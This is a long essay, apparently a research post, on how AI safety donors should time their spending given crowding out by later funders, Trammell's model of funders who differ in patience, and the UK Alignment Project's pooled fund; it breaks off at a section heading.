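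A spending schedule for the whole community does not apply to each member separately. Suppose the community has $4 billion and should spend 12% of it, or $480 million, this year, but everyone else will spend only $120 million. A donor with $200,000 should give all of it, rather than 12% ($24,000), because the community would still be far below the target. If other funders overshoot the target in a later year, the same donor should give nothing that year.

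Michael Dickens built a simpler model that also has no outside money. It pools all AI safety donors, who decide once a decade how much to spend. Its inputs are the donors' capital, the return on that capital, and the median and spread of both the amount of research needed and AI's arrival date. One could represent outsiders by reducing the amount of research needed, but the model would then treat their work as complete from the first day and miss the risk that AI arrives before it is done.

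In Gan's 2026 model, one regulator allocates one company's computing power. Rival companies appear only as a limit on how long the regulator can delay any new capability. The model doesn't include outside funders, but some safety knowledge accumulates without any computing power set aside for it, which is roughly comparable to outside research. This knowledge reduces what the company gains from extra safety compute. If the odds of success instead followed an S-shaped curve and started low, outside research would increase that gain.

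The 2026 debate over saving for an intelligence explosion pays much more attention to outside money, though with simpler mathematics. Forethought lists crowding out by new money among the objections to MacAskill and Davidson's case for waiting, and Carol N's reply rests mainly on the growth of other donors' giving. Her recommendation to spend 30–50% of today's budget comes to 9–15% a year if spread evenly from August 2026 to the end of 2029, and the 5% she attributes to MacAskill comes to about 1.5% a year. Her annual range falls within that of the 2022 model, but the agreement is weak evidence because her calculation leaves out that model's research stock and arrival date and adds other donors, which the model omits.

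### Trammell's objections

Philip Trammell, who studies funders with different levels of patience, commented on the 2022 model soon after it appeared. He thought it was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget, provided that AI developers and other actors would behave the same way whatever that person did. A funder who controls only part of the budget faces a game, in which the best plan depends on what the others do and how they respond. Trammell's own model is a simple game of this kind, which partly explains why his conclusions differ. Games quickly become too hard to solve as one adds realistic detail, and he did not know whether his simplification or the 2022 model's was the better guide for AI safety.

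Cook accepted this as a fair point. The project had begun with work to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, which had essentially one large funder. He agreed that treating funders as a single actor described work on existential risk less well, but thought it was good enough because those funders shared a goal. He also doubted that the funders' work had much effect on how AI companies behaved. Companies could in principle do less safety work because others were doing it, but he was "pretty sure this isn't happening".

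The argument that funders share a goal was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Cook and Corlouer assumed that Open Philanthropy had supplied two-thirds of all past spending on AI risk. In the 2026 estimates used for the low and high cases, donors together provide about half of the spending outside AI companies, and about 15% once Anthropic's safety compute is included. Governments and companies have their own aims, and no philanthropist sets their budgets.

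Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. One concerned the model's "fire alarm", a period just before AI arrives when everyone knows it is coming and the funder can spend some of its remaining money. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 during it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends $100 million and the model counts in millions, the spending produces 3.2 times as much research before the alarm as during it. If the model counts in dollars, it produces 100 times as much. If the model counts in billions, the same sum produces more research during the alarm than before it.

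Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that using millions as the unit avoids the reversal. In a future version he expected to use the same power for both periods and multiply the later one by a constant, which would remove the problem. The Monte Carlo simulation already used the same returns before and after the alarm. The error therefore doesn't affect the 5–35% range, but the separate finding that a six-month alarm would raise *U* by 36% still depends on the unit.

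Correcting the units would not address Trammell's objection about other actors. If a foundation's early grants led a government to spend less later, the model would overstate the value of those grants. Of the four ways to represent outsiders, only self-growing research lets early spending affect outsiders' work, and it can only increase that work.

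## How later funders react to what earlier funders have done

Trammell's objection was that other funders respond to what a donor does. The simplest way to include their responses is through the response coefficient, *k*. If *m*₁ is the marginal value of early spending and *m*₂ the marginal value of later spending, an early dollar is worth

*m*₁ + *k* × *m*₂.

The dollar does its own work now, and it also changes later spending by *k* dollars, each worth *m*₂.

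In Kaufman's example, *m*₁ is 1 and *m*₂ is 0.1, because others spend ten times as much next year. An early dollar is still worth 0.9 if next year's funders cut their spending by a dollar in response, and 1.1 if they add a dollar. Their reaction makes little difference because each dollar they withdraw or add would achieve only a tenth as much as the early dollar. The table shows how this changes with the size of later spending.

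| Others' spending next year | *k* = −1 | *k* = −0.5 | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as this year | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 times this year's | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.33 | 4.3 |
| 10 times this year's | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.0 |

Other funders will also react to a donor who waits. A dollar given next year is worth *m*₂ × (1 + *k*), where *k* here measures how other funders adjust in that same year. With full crowding out in both years and tenfold growth, a dollar achieves 0.9 if given now and nothing if given next year. Crowding out therefore lowers the value of safety donations overall but makes early ones look even better relative to late ones.

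If the late entrant might never arrive, the loss from crowding out depends on which funders react. Suppose there is a 70% chance of the tenfold growth and a 30% chance of no growth. A late entrant that never arrives has no spending to cut, so if only the late entrant reacts, the loss from full crowding out is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. If the existing funders cut back too, the loss is 0.37.

### When reactions matter a great deal

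Later funders' reactions matter most when a later dollar is worth nearly as much as an early one, as in the top row of the table. They can also matter when later money is plentiful, if that money makes further research more valuable.

In the stock model with a 10% hazard rate and a tenfold jump in research after five years, a dollar is worth 0.454 if spent today and 0.061 if spent in year five. If later funders spend a dollar less for every dollar spent today (full crowding out), the value of today's dollar falls to 0.393, the probability that AI arrives within five years. The dollar then brings research forward without adding to the eventual total, so it helps only if AI arrives before the later funders do.

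A donor who believes in the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model has much more reason to worry about displacing later money than one who assumes logarithmic returns. Suppose late entrants raise the chance of success from 1.8% to 50%, which makes extra research 14 times as valuable. Today's dollar is then worth 0.393 + 0.607 × 14, or about 8.9. Full crowding out again leaves 0.393, which is only 4% of the value without crowding out.

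Some later funders also make all-or-nothing decisions. A legislature might create a testing agency because nobody else tests AI models or because a private scheme has shown that testing works, or it might decide that the private scheme is enough. In Kaufman's example, giving $200,000 now adds 0.182 log units, while the extra $9 million next year adds ln 10, or 2.303. The early gift does no good on balance if it lowers the probability that the $9 million arrives by eight percentage points, and about twice as much good as it would by itself if it raises that probability by eight points.

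### Why one funder's money can replace another's

Economists have studied these reactions mainly in work on *public goods*, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays. Research that prevents an AI catastrophe is one example. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that moving money between contributors may not change how much of a public good they provide.

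His model has people who divide their income between private spending and a public good. They care about the total amount of the public good, but not about who pays for it. Each gives until the last dollar given is worth as much to them as the last dollar spent privately. For any total *g*, this condition determines each person's private spending, *c*ᵢ(*g*), whatever their income. If *y*ᵢ is a person's income, their gift is *y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ(*g*). Adding up all the gifts gives

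*g* = *Y* − Σ *c*ᵢ(*g*),

where *Y* is everyone's combined income. Individual incomes have dropped out, so the total gift depends only on *Y*. Someone who receives an extra dollar from another contributor gives exactly one dollar more, and the person who lost it gives one dollar less.

Suppose two foundations have $90 million and $60 million to divide between AI safety and other causes. Each thinks that doubling its spending on other causes is worth as much as doubling everyone's total spending on safety. Each will then spend as much on other causes as the two together spend on safety. They give $40 million and $10 million to safety, and each has $50 million left for other causes. If a government takes $5 million from each and spends the $10 million on safety, the foundations cut their safety gifts to $35 million and $5 million, so total safety spending stays at $50 million.

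New money from outside raises total safety spending, but by less than the amount given. If a third donor gives $3 million to safety, the foundations withdraw $2 million, so *k* is about −0.67. In this example, with *n* foundations that all continue to give, *k* is −*n*/(*n* + 1), which is −0.9 for nine foundations. The small donor's gift mostly allows the larger ones to spend more on other causes.

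The theorem holds only if the transfer takes place among contributors and does not cause any of them to stop contributing, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) stress in their review, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. If the government in the example takes $15 million from the smaller foundation and spends it on safety, that foundation can withdraw only the $10 million it was giving, so total safety spending rises to $52.5 million. A late entrant that spends nothing today has no current spending to cut, though it can cut its planned spending.

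The assumption that funders know what others will do is also strong. According to Barbieri and Malueg, when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

### Why a project tends to have one kind of funder

Warr's proof doesn't extend directly to several public goods. If two foundations both give to the same two projects, the model has one more equation than unknowns, so its conditions can all hold only by coincidence. The theory in *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) therefore implies that funders with different priorities will specialise and rarely share more than one project.

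Suppose a large foundation with $30 million gives two-thirds of the weight to interpretability and one-third to policy research, while a small one with $6 million does the opposite. With logarithmic returns, the large foundation wants interpretability to receive twice as much as policy research. The small foundation gives all its money to policy research, and the large one gives $24 million to interpretability and $6 million to policy research, bringing the total for policy research to $12 million.

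Now suppose the small foundation spends another $1 million on policy research. The large foundation responds by moving $0.67 million from policy research to interpretability, which restores its preferred ratio. Total safety spending still rises by the full $1 million, so *k* is 0 for the field as a whole, but it is −0.67 for policy research. By the small foundation's own values, its extra money does half as much good as it would have if the large foundation hadn't reacted.

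A small donor can avoid displacing a larger funder's spending by choosing work that the larger funder would not support at any plausible budget. The larger funder's reaction also depends on how closely it tracks total spending on the work. A government department with a fixed grant budget may take years to notice that private donors have already paid for something.

### Giving for its own sake

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if donors care only about the total given, the fraction of people who contribute should shrink towards zero as the population grows. Real charities, however, have large numbers of small donors. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) also concluded that the assumption behind neutrality has "untenable implications" and that economists should reconsider why people give.

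Andreoni (1990) assumed instead that people also get satisfaction from their own gift, which economists call *warm glow*. Someone else's dollar is then not a perfect substitute for their own, so crowding out is incomplete.

Warm glow can bring *k* much closer to zero. Suppose two foundations have $75 million each and the same preferences as in the earlier example. Without warm glow, each gives $25 million to safety, and *k* is −0.67. If each also values doubling its own safety giving half as much as it values doubling total safety giving, each gives $37.5 million, and *k* is −0.25.

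Organisations also have motives similar to warm glow. An agency may want to run its own programme, and a company may want control over research that affects its products. Officials may also lose any budget they don't spend. These pressures would make a later funder less likely to cut its safety spending when a philanthropist has already paid for similar work, but they could also lead it to duplicate that work.

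In laboratory experiments, people's behavior falls somewhere between what the two theories predict. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which researchers unexpectedly moved income between group members. The group's total contributions did not change, as Warr predicted, but individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory required. Such experiments test whether people react as the model assumes when the rules are clear and the sums are small, so they provide little evidence about how governments or AI companies would react.

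### What happened when governments funded charities

In a 2011 study of more than 8,000 American charities, the economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne examined whether government grants reduce private donations. A respected charity may attract both, so simply comparing charities with and without grants would be misleading. They therefore looked for variation in government funding that was unrelated to a charity's appeal to donors.

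Andreoni and Payne found that government grants to charities reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value, almost entirely because the charities cut their fundraising. A $10,000 grant led a charity to spend $1,370 less on fundraising, which reduced donations by $7,271. After counting the savings on fundraising, the charity had about $4,100 more to spend on its work. Donors giving less in response to the grant itself, as Warr's model would suggest, explained little of the drop.

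An AI safety nonprofit with a large early grant might also stop looking for other money. That would give a *k* of around −0.75 for the nonprofit, but probably closer to 0 for the field, because AI safety has a few professional grantmakers who look for projects themselves. When they learn that one group has enough money, they can support another. Money from donors who give only when asked is more likely to leave the field.

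The order of events also differs, because Andreoni and Payne studied how private donors react to government money, while a small AI safety funder needs to know how governments will react to private money. Legislatures don't depend on each charity's fundraising letters to decide what to fund, so the mechanism Andreoni and Payne found is a poor guide to whether a legislature will create a safety programme.

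### What happened when governments funded research

Studies of research spending are closer to the case of AI companies. In 2000, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 sets of results on whether public research money replaces private research money. A third found that it does. This finding was more common in studies of individual firms or smaller units (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

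Part of this difference may come from how public money affects firms that don't receive it. A firm that wins a subsidy may use it for work it would have paid for anyway, while its competitors spend more to keep up or to use what it discovers. Another possible explanation is that public money drives up researchers' salaries, so private research budgets rise without any additional research. This is a serious concern for AI safety, where experienced researchers are scarce. A grant that draws a researcher away from a company adds little if the company then pays more for a replacement.

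Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied government research spending using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Because governments may direct money to industries that are already growing, the study used changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on military priorities. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to roughly a 5% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Employment of researchers rose too, so higher salaries did not explain the increase.

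This estimate is a percentage response, so it must be converted into a response coefficient, *k*, to apply to AI safety. Governments and donors now spend about $310 million a year on safety, and Anthropic's safety compute costs about $710 million. If companies reacted as they did to defence research, a 10% increase in outside spending, or $31 million, would raise Anthropic's spending by about $35 million, which gives a *k* of 1.1.

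Estimates from defence research probably overstate how much AI companies would spend in response to philanthropic safety grants. Defence ministries often pay firms directly, and the firms can use the money to build laboratories and hire staff who then work on commercial products. Most philanthropic safety grants go to universities and nonprofits. Governments are also large customers for weapons, whereas an AI company may earn nothing directly from following up someone else's safety research.

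Pierre Azoulay and three co-authors studied outside research of this kind in 2019, using grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. Committees organised by scientific field score the applications, and institutes organised largely by disease decide which to fund, mostly by each application's rank within its committee. Equally good applications can therefore succeed or fail depending on which others their committee considered. This gave some areas of research more money for reasons unrelated to their promise.

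The researchers found that an extra $10 million in grants led to 2.7 additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies. The companies were building on public research, and more than half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

Patents do not measure how much companies spend, so the result gives no value for *k*. The result also depends on a strong commercial incentive. A drug company may turn published research into a product it can sell for years, while published safety research may make an AI company's product only slightly easier to sell. The comparison fits research on making models more reliable, which customers will pay for, better than research on preventing a model from deceiving its developers.

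These studies give a range for *k* from about −0.75 to 1.1. If others' spending is about to grow tenfold, an early dollar is worth between 0.93 and 1.11, so a donor doesn't need a more precise estimate of *k*. If their spending is about to triple, an early dollar is worth between 0.75 and 1.37, and a more precise estimate would be useful.

### Companies and governments as late entrants

Published safety research answers questions that a company would otherwise have paid its own staff to study, and it makes some of the company's other research easier. It is likely to reduce the company's own safety spending (crowding out) when outsiders and companies would do nearly the same work, such as testing a model for a known dangerous ability. It is more likely to increase that spending (crowding in) when outsiders develop a method that only a company can apply to its most advanced models.

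OpenAI has described a similar division of labour. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its announcement of a grant for outside researchers, says that leading AI developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing power, while independent researchers are well placed to do conceptual and theoretical work. It adds that in many kinds of useful research AI companies "do not retain a comparative advantage". If so, grants for theoretical work displace little company research. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting its outside grants as additional to its own work, and it could use the claim that outsiders are better at some research to justify doing less of it.

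Cook was fairly sure that safety work by others was not leading companies to do less of their own. In 2022 there was so little outside research that companies could hardly have relied on it instead. That could change if the new donors pay for thousands of outside researchers.

Governments have less reason than AI companies to cut their own safety spending when philanthropists fund the work. They do not sell AI models, and officials need research to base safety standards on. A philanthropist who pays for that research may therefore make it easier to start a public programme. But governments do cut back when they consider a problem solved or when a private organisation offers to take over a public duty. If a philanthropist pays a regulator's testing bill every year, the finance ministry may find it easier to refuse the regulator's next budget request.

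### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a useful place to look for these reactions because it brings governments, companies and philanthropists into a single fund. It pays for research on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. One theoretical reason for a joint fund comes from a case described by Faias and colleagues, in which one person pays for a public good and two others pay nothing. If each of the two gives the payer $1, the payer has $2 more and will spend part of it on the public good. All three are better off if each giver values that extra spending at more than $1.

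In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched its alignment research project with over £15 million. The government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, also promised up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services and invited other funders to join. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

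The project's announcements give amounts for only three contributors.

| Contributor | Stated contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research organisation CIFAR | Up to C$1 million, for Canadian research |
| UK AI Security Institute and two other British public funders | No amount given |
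| Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, the Australian AI Safety Institute and several smaller funders | No amount given |

Some of these contributions may not be money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would supply computing resources. The fund's contributors also set some of their own rules. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), some funders apply their own scoring on top of the common criteria, and some accept applications from for-profit companies while others don't.

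A contribution is *additional* if it pays for safety research that would not otherwise have happened. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project probably isn't additional, or not by much. When the project opened, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) described the contribution as specifically for Canadian research. Four Canadian projects later received C$165,000 each for one year. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) counts them among the sixteen projects in CIFAR's own research programme. Without the Alignment Project, that programme might well have spent the money on other Canadian safety research. Adding the two programmes together would also count these four grants twice.

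Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, raises a similar question. It had already awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety programme, and it presented its part in the coalition as building on that programme (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). It did not state the size of its contribution or whether its total safety budget had grown.

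OpenAI made the clearest claim that its money was additional, saying that its grant created no new selection process and increased the number of approved projects the fund could support in the current round. The average grant is about £450,000, so its £5.6 million would pay for roughly 12 of the 60 projects. The claim is plausible if the other funders' contributions were already fixed and the institute had more good proposals than it could fund.

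Even then, the grant would add its full amount to safety spending only if OpenAI did not spend less on safety elsewhere. OpenAI says its support for the project complements its internal work, but it does not publish its safety budget. If the company spends as much on safety compute as Anthropic does, a cut of about 1%, too small for any outsider to detect, would cancel out the entire $7.5 million.

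Amazon's computing credits are more likely to add to the total support for safety research, because Amazon would probably otherwise have offered the same capacity to customers with no interest in safety. How much the credits help the field depends on whether researchers would have used their grants to buy the computing power anyway.

The fund's growth looks like crowding in. Another £12 million followed the initial £15 million within seven months, which would give a *k* of 0.8 if the first money had caused all the rest. The true *k* is lower if any of the new partners would have supported safety research by another route. But the initial spending had provided the institute with reviewers and vetted proposals, and OpenAI cited both as reasons to give through the fund. A year earlier, it would have been harder for a company to support outside research without choosing the recipients itself.

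The institute's later plans are harder to interpret. In February, the UK government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, the project's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, said that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason. The new partners' money may have allowed it to spend more in the first round and less in a second, which would be crowding out over time. It may also have lacked the staff to run a second round while supervising 60 projects, or decided that other research was more urgent.

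The grants may have changed some researchers' work more than others'. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Schmidt Sciences had already supported LawZero's safety research, so a philanthropist might well have paid for the project if the fund had refused. Another grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems. Without the grant, they might have worked on something unrelated to AI.

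The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund invites proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*Grants*). The institute's Alignment Project judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. Its applicants have to explain why they need the money, but whether the research would happen without the grant isn't one of the criteria. Applicants also have a strong incentive to say that their research depends on the grant.

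The 41 shortlisted proposals that the institute did not fund could provide better evidence. If 10 of them went ahead at a similar scale with other money, that would suggest that about a quarter of the 60 funded projects would also have gone ahead without the Alignment Project. This estimate would probably be too low, because the rejected proposals may have been weaker and so less attractive to other funders. A closer comparison would use only proposals that narrowly succeeded or narrowly failed, much as Azoulay and his co-authors used chance differences in committee rankings. A small donor could also use the list to find projects that a large funder had considered and declined, although some may have been turned down for good reason.

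## What happens when funders differ in patience

The response coefficient measures how much later funders change their spending, but funders can also change when they spend. A foundation that sees others paying for a cause now may keep its money invested and spend it when theirs runs out. Trammell had such reactions in mind when he criticised Cook and Corlouer's single-funder model. In the 2024 version of his own paper, he shows that patient funders may do best to wait while less patient ones pay, even if their patience differs only slightly. Taken at face value, this result implies that small, patient AI safety donors should hold on to their money.

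### Two funders and one cause

The model has two funders who pay for the same public good. It is a flow model, meaning that the benefit at each moment depends only on their total spending at that moment. Each funder has a fixed sum that it will eventually spend entirely on this good, so it chooses only when to spend it. The funders disagree only about how much a delay reduces the value of a benefit.

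People who support the same causes differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of the effective altruism movement in which 377 people answered a question about time preference. Of these, 44% gave a rate of zero and 10% gave a rate of 5% a year or more. The discount rates that governments publish for judging public projects also vary by country.

Funders with identical values can have different discount rates if they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. If safety spending stops helping once advanced AI arrives, the chance that AI arrives before the money is spent lowers the value of later spending, just as time preference does. A hazard rate of 10% a year for AI's arrival therefore adds ten percentage points to a funder's discount rate.

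### Why the less patient funder pays first

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's theory implies that funders with different priorities will specialise in different projects. Trammell treats spending at each date as a separate project, so his funders specialise in when they spend.

In equilibrium, the less patient funder must do all its spending before the patient funder does any, which is called the polarised equilibrium. If the patient funder instead gave in 2027 and the less patient one in 2032, the less patient one would do better to give earlier. The patient funder must think that a dollar does at least as much good in 2027 as in 2032, or it would wait, and the less patient funder cares even more about 2027 relative to 2032. The same argument applies to any other pair of dates.

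Within its own period, each funder spreads its money as it would if it were alone. If both commit to their schedules at the same time, total spending can't jump when one takes over from the other. After a jump upwards, the patient funder would gain by moving some money to just before the switch. After a fall, the less patient funder would gain by moving some to just after it. Only one switching date avoids a jump and uses up both budgets:

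*T* = ln(*M*)/*a*(H), where *M* = 1 + (*B*(H) × *a*(H))/(*B*(L) × *a*(L)).

*T* is the number of years until the switch. H marks the less patient funder, who has the higher discount rate, and L marks the patient one. *B* is a funder's budget at the start, and *a* is the fraction of its remaining money that it would spend each year if nobody else paid. That fraction is

*a* = (*r* × η − *r* + δ)/η,

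where δ is the funder's discount rate, *r* is the yearly return on savings and η is how steeply returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, η is 1 and *a* is simply the discount rate. *M* therefore depends on how much each funder would spend at the outset if it were alone. By the switching date, the less patient funder's spending, after allowing for interest, has fallen to 1/*M* of its starting level.

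Two funders might each have $10 million and logarithmic returns to spending, with discount rates of 30% and 10%. Alone, they would start by spending $3 million and $1 million a year, so *M* is 1 + 3/1, or 4. The switch comes after ln(4)/0.3, or 4.6 years. The return on savings doesn't affect this date when returns to spending are logarithmic, so this example assumes it is zero. The less patient funder starts at $4 million a year and cuts its spending by 30% a year, compounded continuously, until it runs out of money at $1 million a year. The patient funder takes over at that level, which is 10% of its untouched $10 million, and then cuts its spending by 10% a year.

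The patient funder has a strong reason to wait. After 4.6 years, money for the cause is four times as scarce as at the start, but the patient funder discounts benefits by only 37% over that time. A dollar saved until then is therefore worth 2.5 times as much to it as a dollar given at once. To the less patient funder, a dollar is worth the same whenever it is given before the switch, but only about a third as much if given in year ten.

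### Why moving first pays

The result changes if the less patient funder commits to a schedule first and the patient funder then chooses its own. The formula for *T* stays the same, but *M* becomes smaller:

*M* = 1 + *f* × (*B*(H) × *a*(H))/(*B*(L) × *a*(L)).

The factor *f* is always below 1 and shrinks as the gap between the two discount rates grows. (Trammell writes η for *f* and γ for the steepness of returns.) With logarithmic returns, *f* is e^(δ(L)/δ(H) − 1), which is e^(−2/3), or 0.51, in the example. *M* falls to 2.54, and the switch comes after 3.1 years instead of 4.6. The less patient funder now starts at $4.9 million a year and is still spending $1.95 million a year when its money runs out. The patient funder then starts at $1 million a year, so total spending drops by about half.

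The less patient funder gains because it wants the patient funder's money spent sooner. If both funders fix their schedules at the same time, the less patient one can't make this happen, because running out early would leave a period with no spending. If the patient funder can respond, the less patient one can spend quickly, knowing that the other will then start spending. The patient funder can't credibly threaten to wait the full 4.6 years, because its best plan is to start spending as soon as the other's money runs out.

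In practice, funders usually watch one another and adjust rather than commit to schedules in advance. Trammell therefore also analyses a game in which both funders can keep observing past spending and revising their plans, and finds that its only polarised equilibrium follows the first-mover schedule. The less patient funder can create the same situation by spending its money, without announcing a schedule.

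### Slight differences and possible agreements

The polarised equilibrium exists no matter how small the difference in discount rates. If the rates were 10.1% and 10%, with equal budgets, the patient funder would still give nothing for 6.9 years. The same difference would have far less effect on someone saving for their own retirement, who would spend 10% of their savings a year instead of 10.1%.

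Small differences in patience determine who pays but hardly affect how much the cause receives. With rates of 10.1% and 10%, total spending starts at about $2 million a year, almost exactly what either funder would choose if it controlled all $20 million. The patient funder also has little reason to wait, because a dollar saved until the switch is worth only 0.7% more to it than a dollar given at the start. A slight preference for steady giving, or a charity's plea for help this year, would outweigh that. The prediction that the patient funder will wait is much more robust when the two rates are 20 points apart.

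The game has many other equilibria. Trammell chooses the polarised one because it is the only one that resembles the outcome of a game with a known end date as that date moves further into the future. Without a fixed end date, funders can also keep cooperating. He proves that any feasible outcome both funders prefer to the polarised one can be an equilibrium, because each can threaten to return to the polarised schedule if the other breaks the agreement.

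In one simple agreement of this kind, each funder spends its own money at the rate it would choose if it were alone, so in the example they start by spending $3 million and $1 million a year. Both do better than in the polarised equilibrium, partly because total spending declines smoothly instead of dropping by half. The patient funder is the one tempted to break the agreement by holding back its money while the other spends.

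An agreement also has to keep each funder's share of the remaining money within certain limits. If the patient funder held too much of it, that funder would prefer to stop cooperating, and if it held too little, the other funder would. Trammell's proof shows that funders can always divide the payments so that neither happens. But the threats work only if funders can see what others spend. This condition is hard to meet in AI safety because the leading companies don't publish their yearly safety budgets.

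According to Trammell, economists studying repeated giving to public goods almost always assume that funders share a discount rate, meaning they are equally patient. An exception he doesn't mention is *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good* (Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana, 2017), which studied a project that people pay for gradually until it is complete. It concluded that if contributors' patience differs enough, the less patient ones cut back as the project progresses. Zhang and Zou (2025), in *Corrigendum*, found an error in the solution and showed that the more patient contributors cut back instead. They also found that a bigger difference in patience makes the project finish earlier, not later.

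In Trammell's model, patient funders pay last, but this result may not apply to a project that is useful only when complete.

### When the less patient funder expects no later money

The less patient funder can exploit the patient one only if it expects the patient one to contribute. Trammell also considers a less patient funder who expects no one else to contribute. This funder behaves as if motivated purely by warm glow and spends 30% of its remaining budget each year.

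In the example, the less patient funder starts by spending $3 million a year. The patient funder spends nothing for 2.3 years, until the other's spending has fallen to $1.5 million a year. That is 10% of the $15 million the two have left between them, which is what the patient funder would spend if it controlled all the money. From then on, the patient funder adds just enough to keep total spending at the level it considers ideal.

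The table compares the four outcomes for funders with $10 million each. The last two columns, one for each funder, show how much total spending would have to change at every date to be worth as much to that funder as moving from the first-mover outcome to the one in the row.

| How the funders behave | Patient funder starts | Total spending at the outset | Value to the less patient funder | Value to the patient funder |
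|---|---|---|---|---|
| The less patient funder moves first | After 3.1 years | $4.9 million a year | – | – |
| Both commit at the same time | After 4.6 years | $4.0 million a year | −4.5% | +7.3% |
| The less patient funder expects no later money | After 2.3 years | $3.0 million a year | −15% | +12% |
| Each spends at its own rate | At once | $4.0 million a year | +5.2% | +2.0% |

The less patient funder loses most when it doesn't foresee the other's money, because it saves for years the other would have paid for anyway. A small safety donor who ignores future spending by governments and AI companies makes a similar mistake. But a donor who spends everything, expecting others to take over, can do worse if their money never comes.

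### What a minimum payout costs

A minimum payout rule, like the one American private foundations face, prevents a patient funder from waiting. Trammell finds that such a rule can be almost as bad for a small patient funder as losing its entire budget, measured by the fraction of its money that the funder would give up to escape the rule.

The next table applies a minimum payout of 10% a year to the example with discount rates of 30% and 10%. The patient funder would choose this rate anyway if nobody else gave to the cause, so in that case the rule would not make it worse off.

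| Patient funder's share of all the money | Wait without the rule | Cost of the rule, as a share of its budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 years | 10% |
| 10% | 9.0 years | 53% |
| 1% | 16.8 years | 88% |

A smaller patient funder would like to wait longer, and money for the cause will be scarcer when it gives. The rule forces it to spend much of its budget in years when the other funder is already spending heavily, so its dollars achieve little. The rule even helps the less patient funder, which can take the forced gifts into account and move more of its own money to the early years.

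A cap on how fast funders may spend never does comparable harm to the less patient funder. At worst, it stops that funder from concentrating its spending at the start, and the benefit of doing so is limited. A patient funder's gain from waiting grows without limit as its share of the money shrinks.

A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2021 would have set a minimum payout for donor-advised funds, which have none. When Trammell wrote about the bill, American donor-advised funds held almost $150 billion and were taking in money faster than they paid it out. He points out that patient donors could have good reasons for this. But payouts could also be slow because donors took the tax deduction and never decided where to give, so it's impossible to tell from the totals alone how much of the money belongs to people with a plan.

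### Where the model fits AI safety

The model fits best when two existing donors with savings disagree about how soon AI will arrive. Suppose they have equal budgets and no time preference, and their hazard rates are 4.5% and 14% a year, as the forecasts of Ord and one of his readers implied. If the donor with the 14% rate spends first, the other should wait 6.8 years, even though it sees a 26% chance that AI arrives before then.

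This division of labour is appealing because each donor pays for the period it considers most important, but it depends on neither donor changing its mind. If AI hasn't arrived after several years, the donor who expected it soon may have lowered its hazard rate and kept some money back. The 2024 model holds discount rates and investment returns constant. An earlier report, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), considers funders of a shared public good and allows the good's cost, the interest rate and the discount rate to vary over time.

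Late entrants differ from the funder who gives later in the model, who has had its money from the start and chooses to wait. A government has no fixed sum set aside for AI safety, and an AI company's safety budget can grow with its revenue. The new donors have something closer to a fixed pool, but lock-ups stop most of them from spending it yet, however impatient they are.

There are signs that the new donors will give quickly once they can sell. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider of donor-advised funds that works with Anthropic, told the Associated Press that he expects this younger generation to give more quickly, according to KSL, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Berger gets his figure of roughly $40 billion a year by assuming that donors spend 10% of their assets annually, as he explains in an interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40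 billion philanthropy boom*. In Trammell's model with logarithmic returns, a lone funder who spends 10% a year has a discount rate of 10%. A small donor who sees a 10% yearly chance of AI's arrival and has no time preference has the same discount rate.

The first-mover advantage in the model also depends on the other funder being able to start whenever it likes, so that one funder's fast spending leads the other to spend sooner. But a safety donor who spends everything this winter won't make locked-up shares available any sooner. If the donor is large enough to matter, the field may then be short of money until spring, so it is better to spread the spending over that period.

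### How the advice reverses

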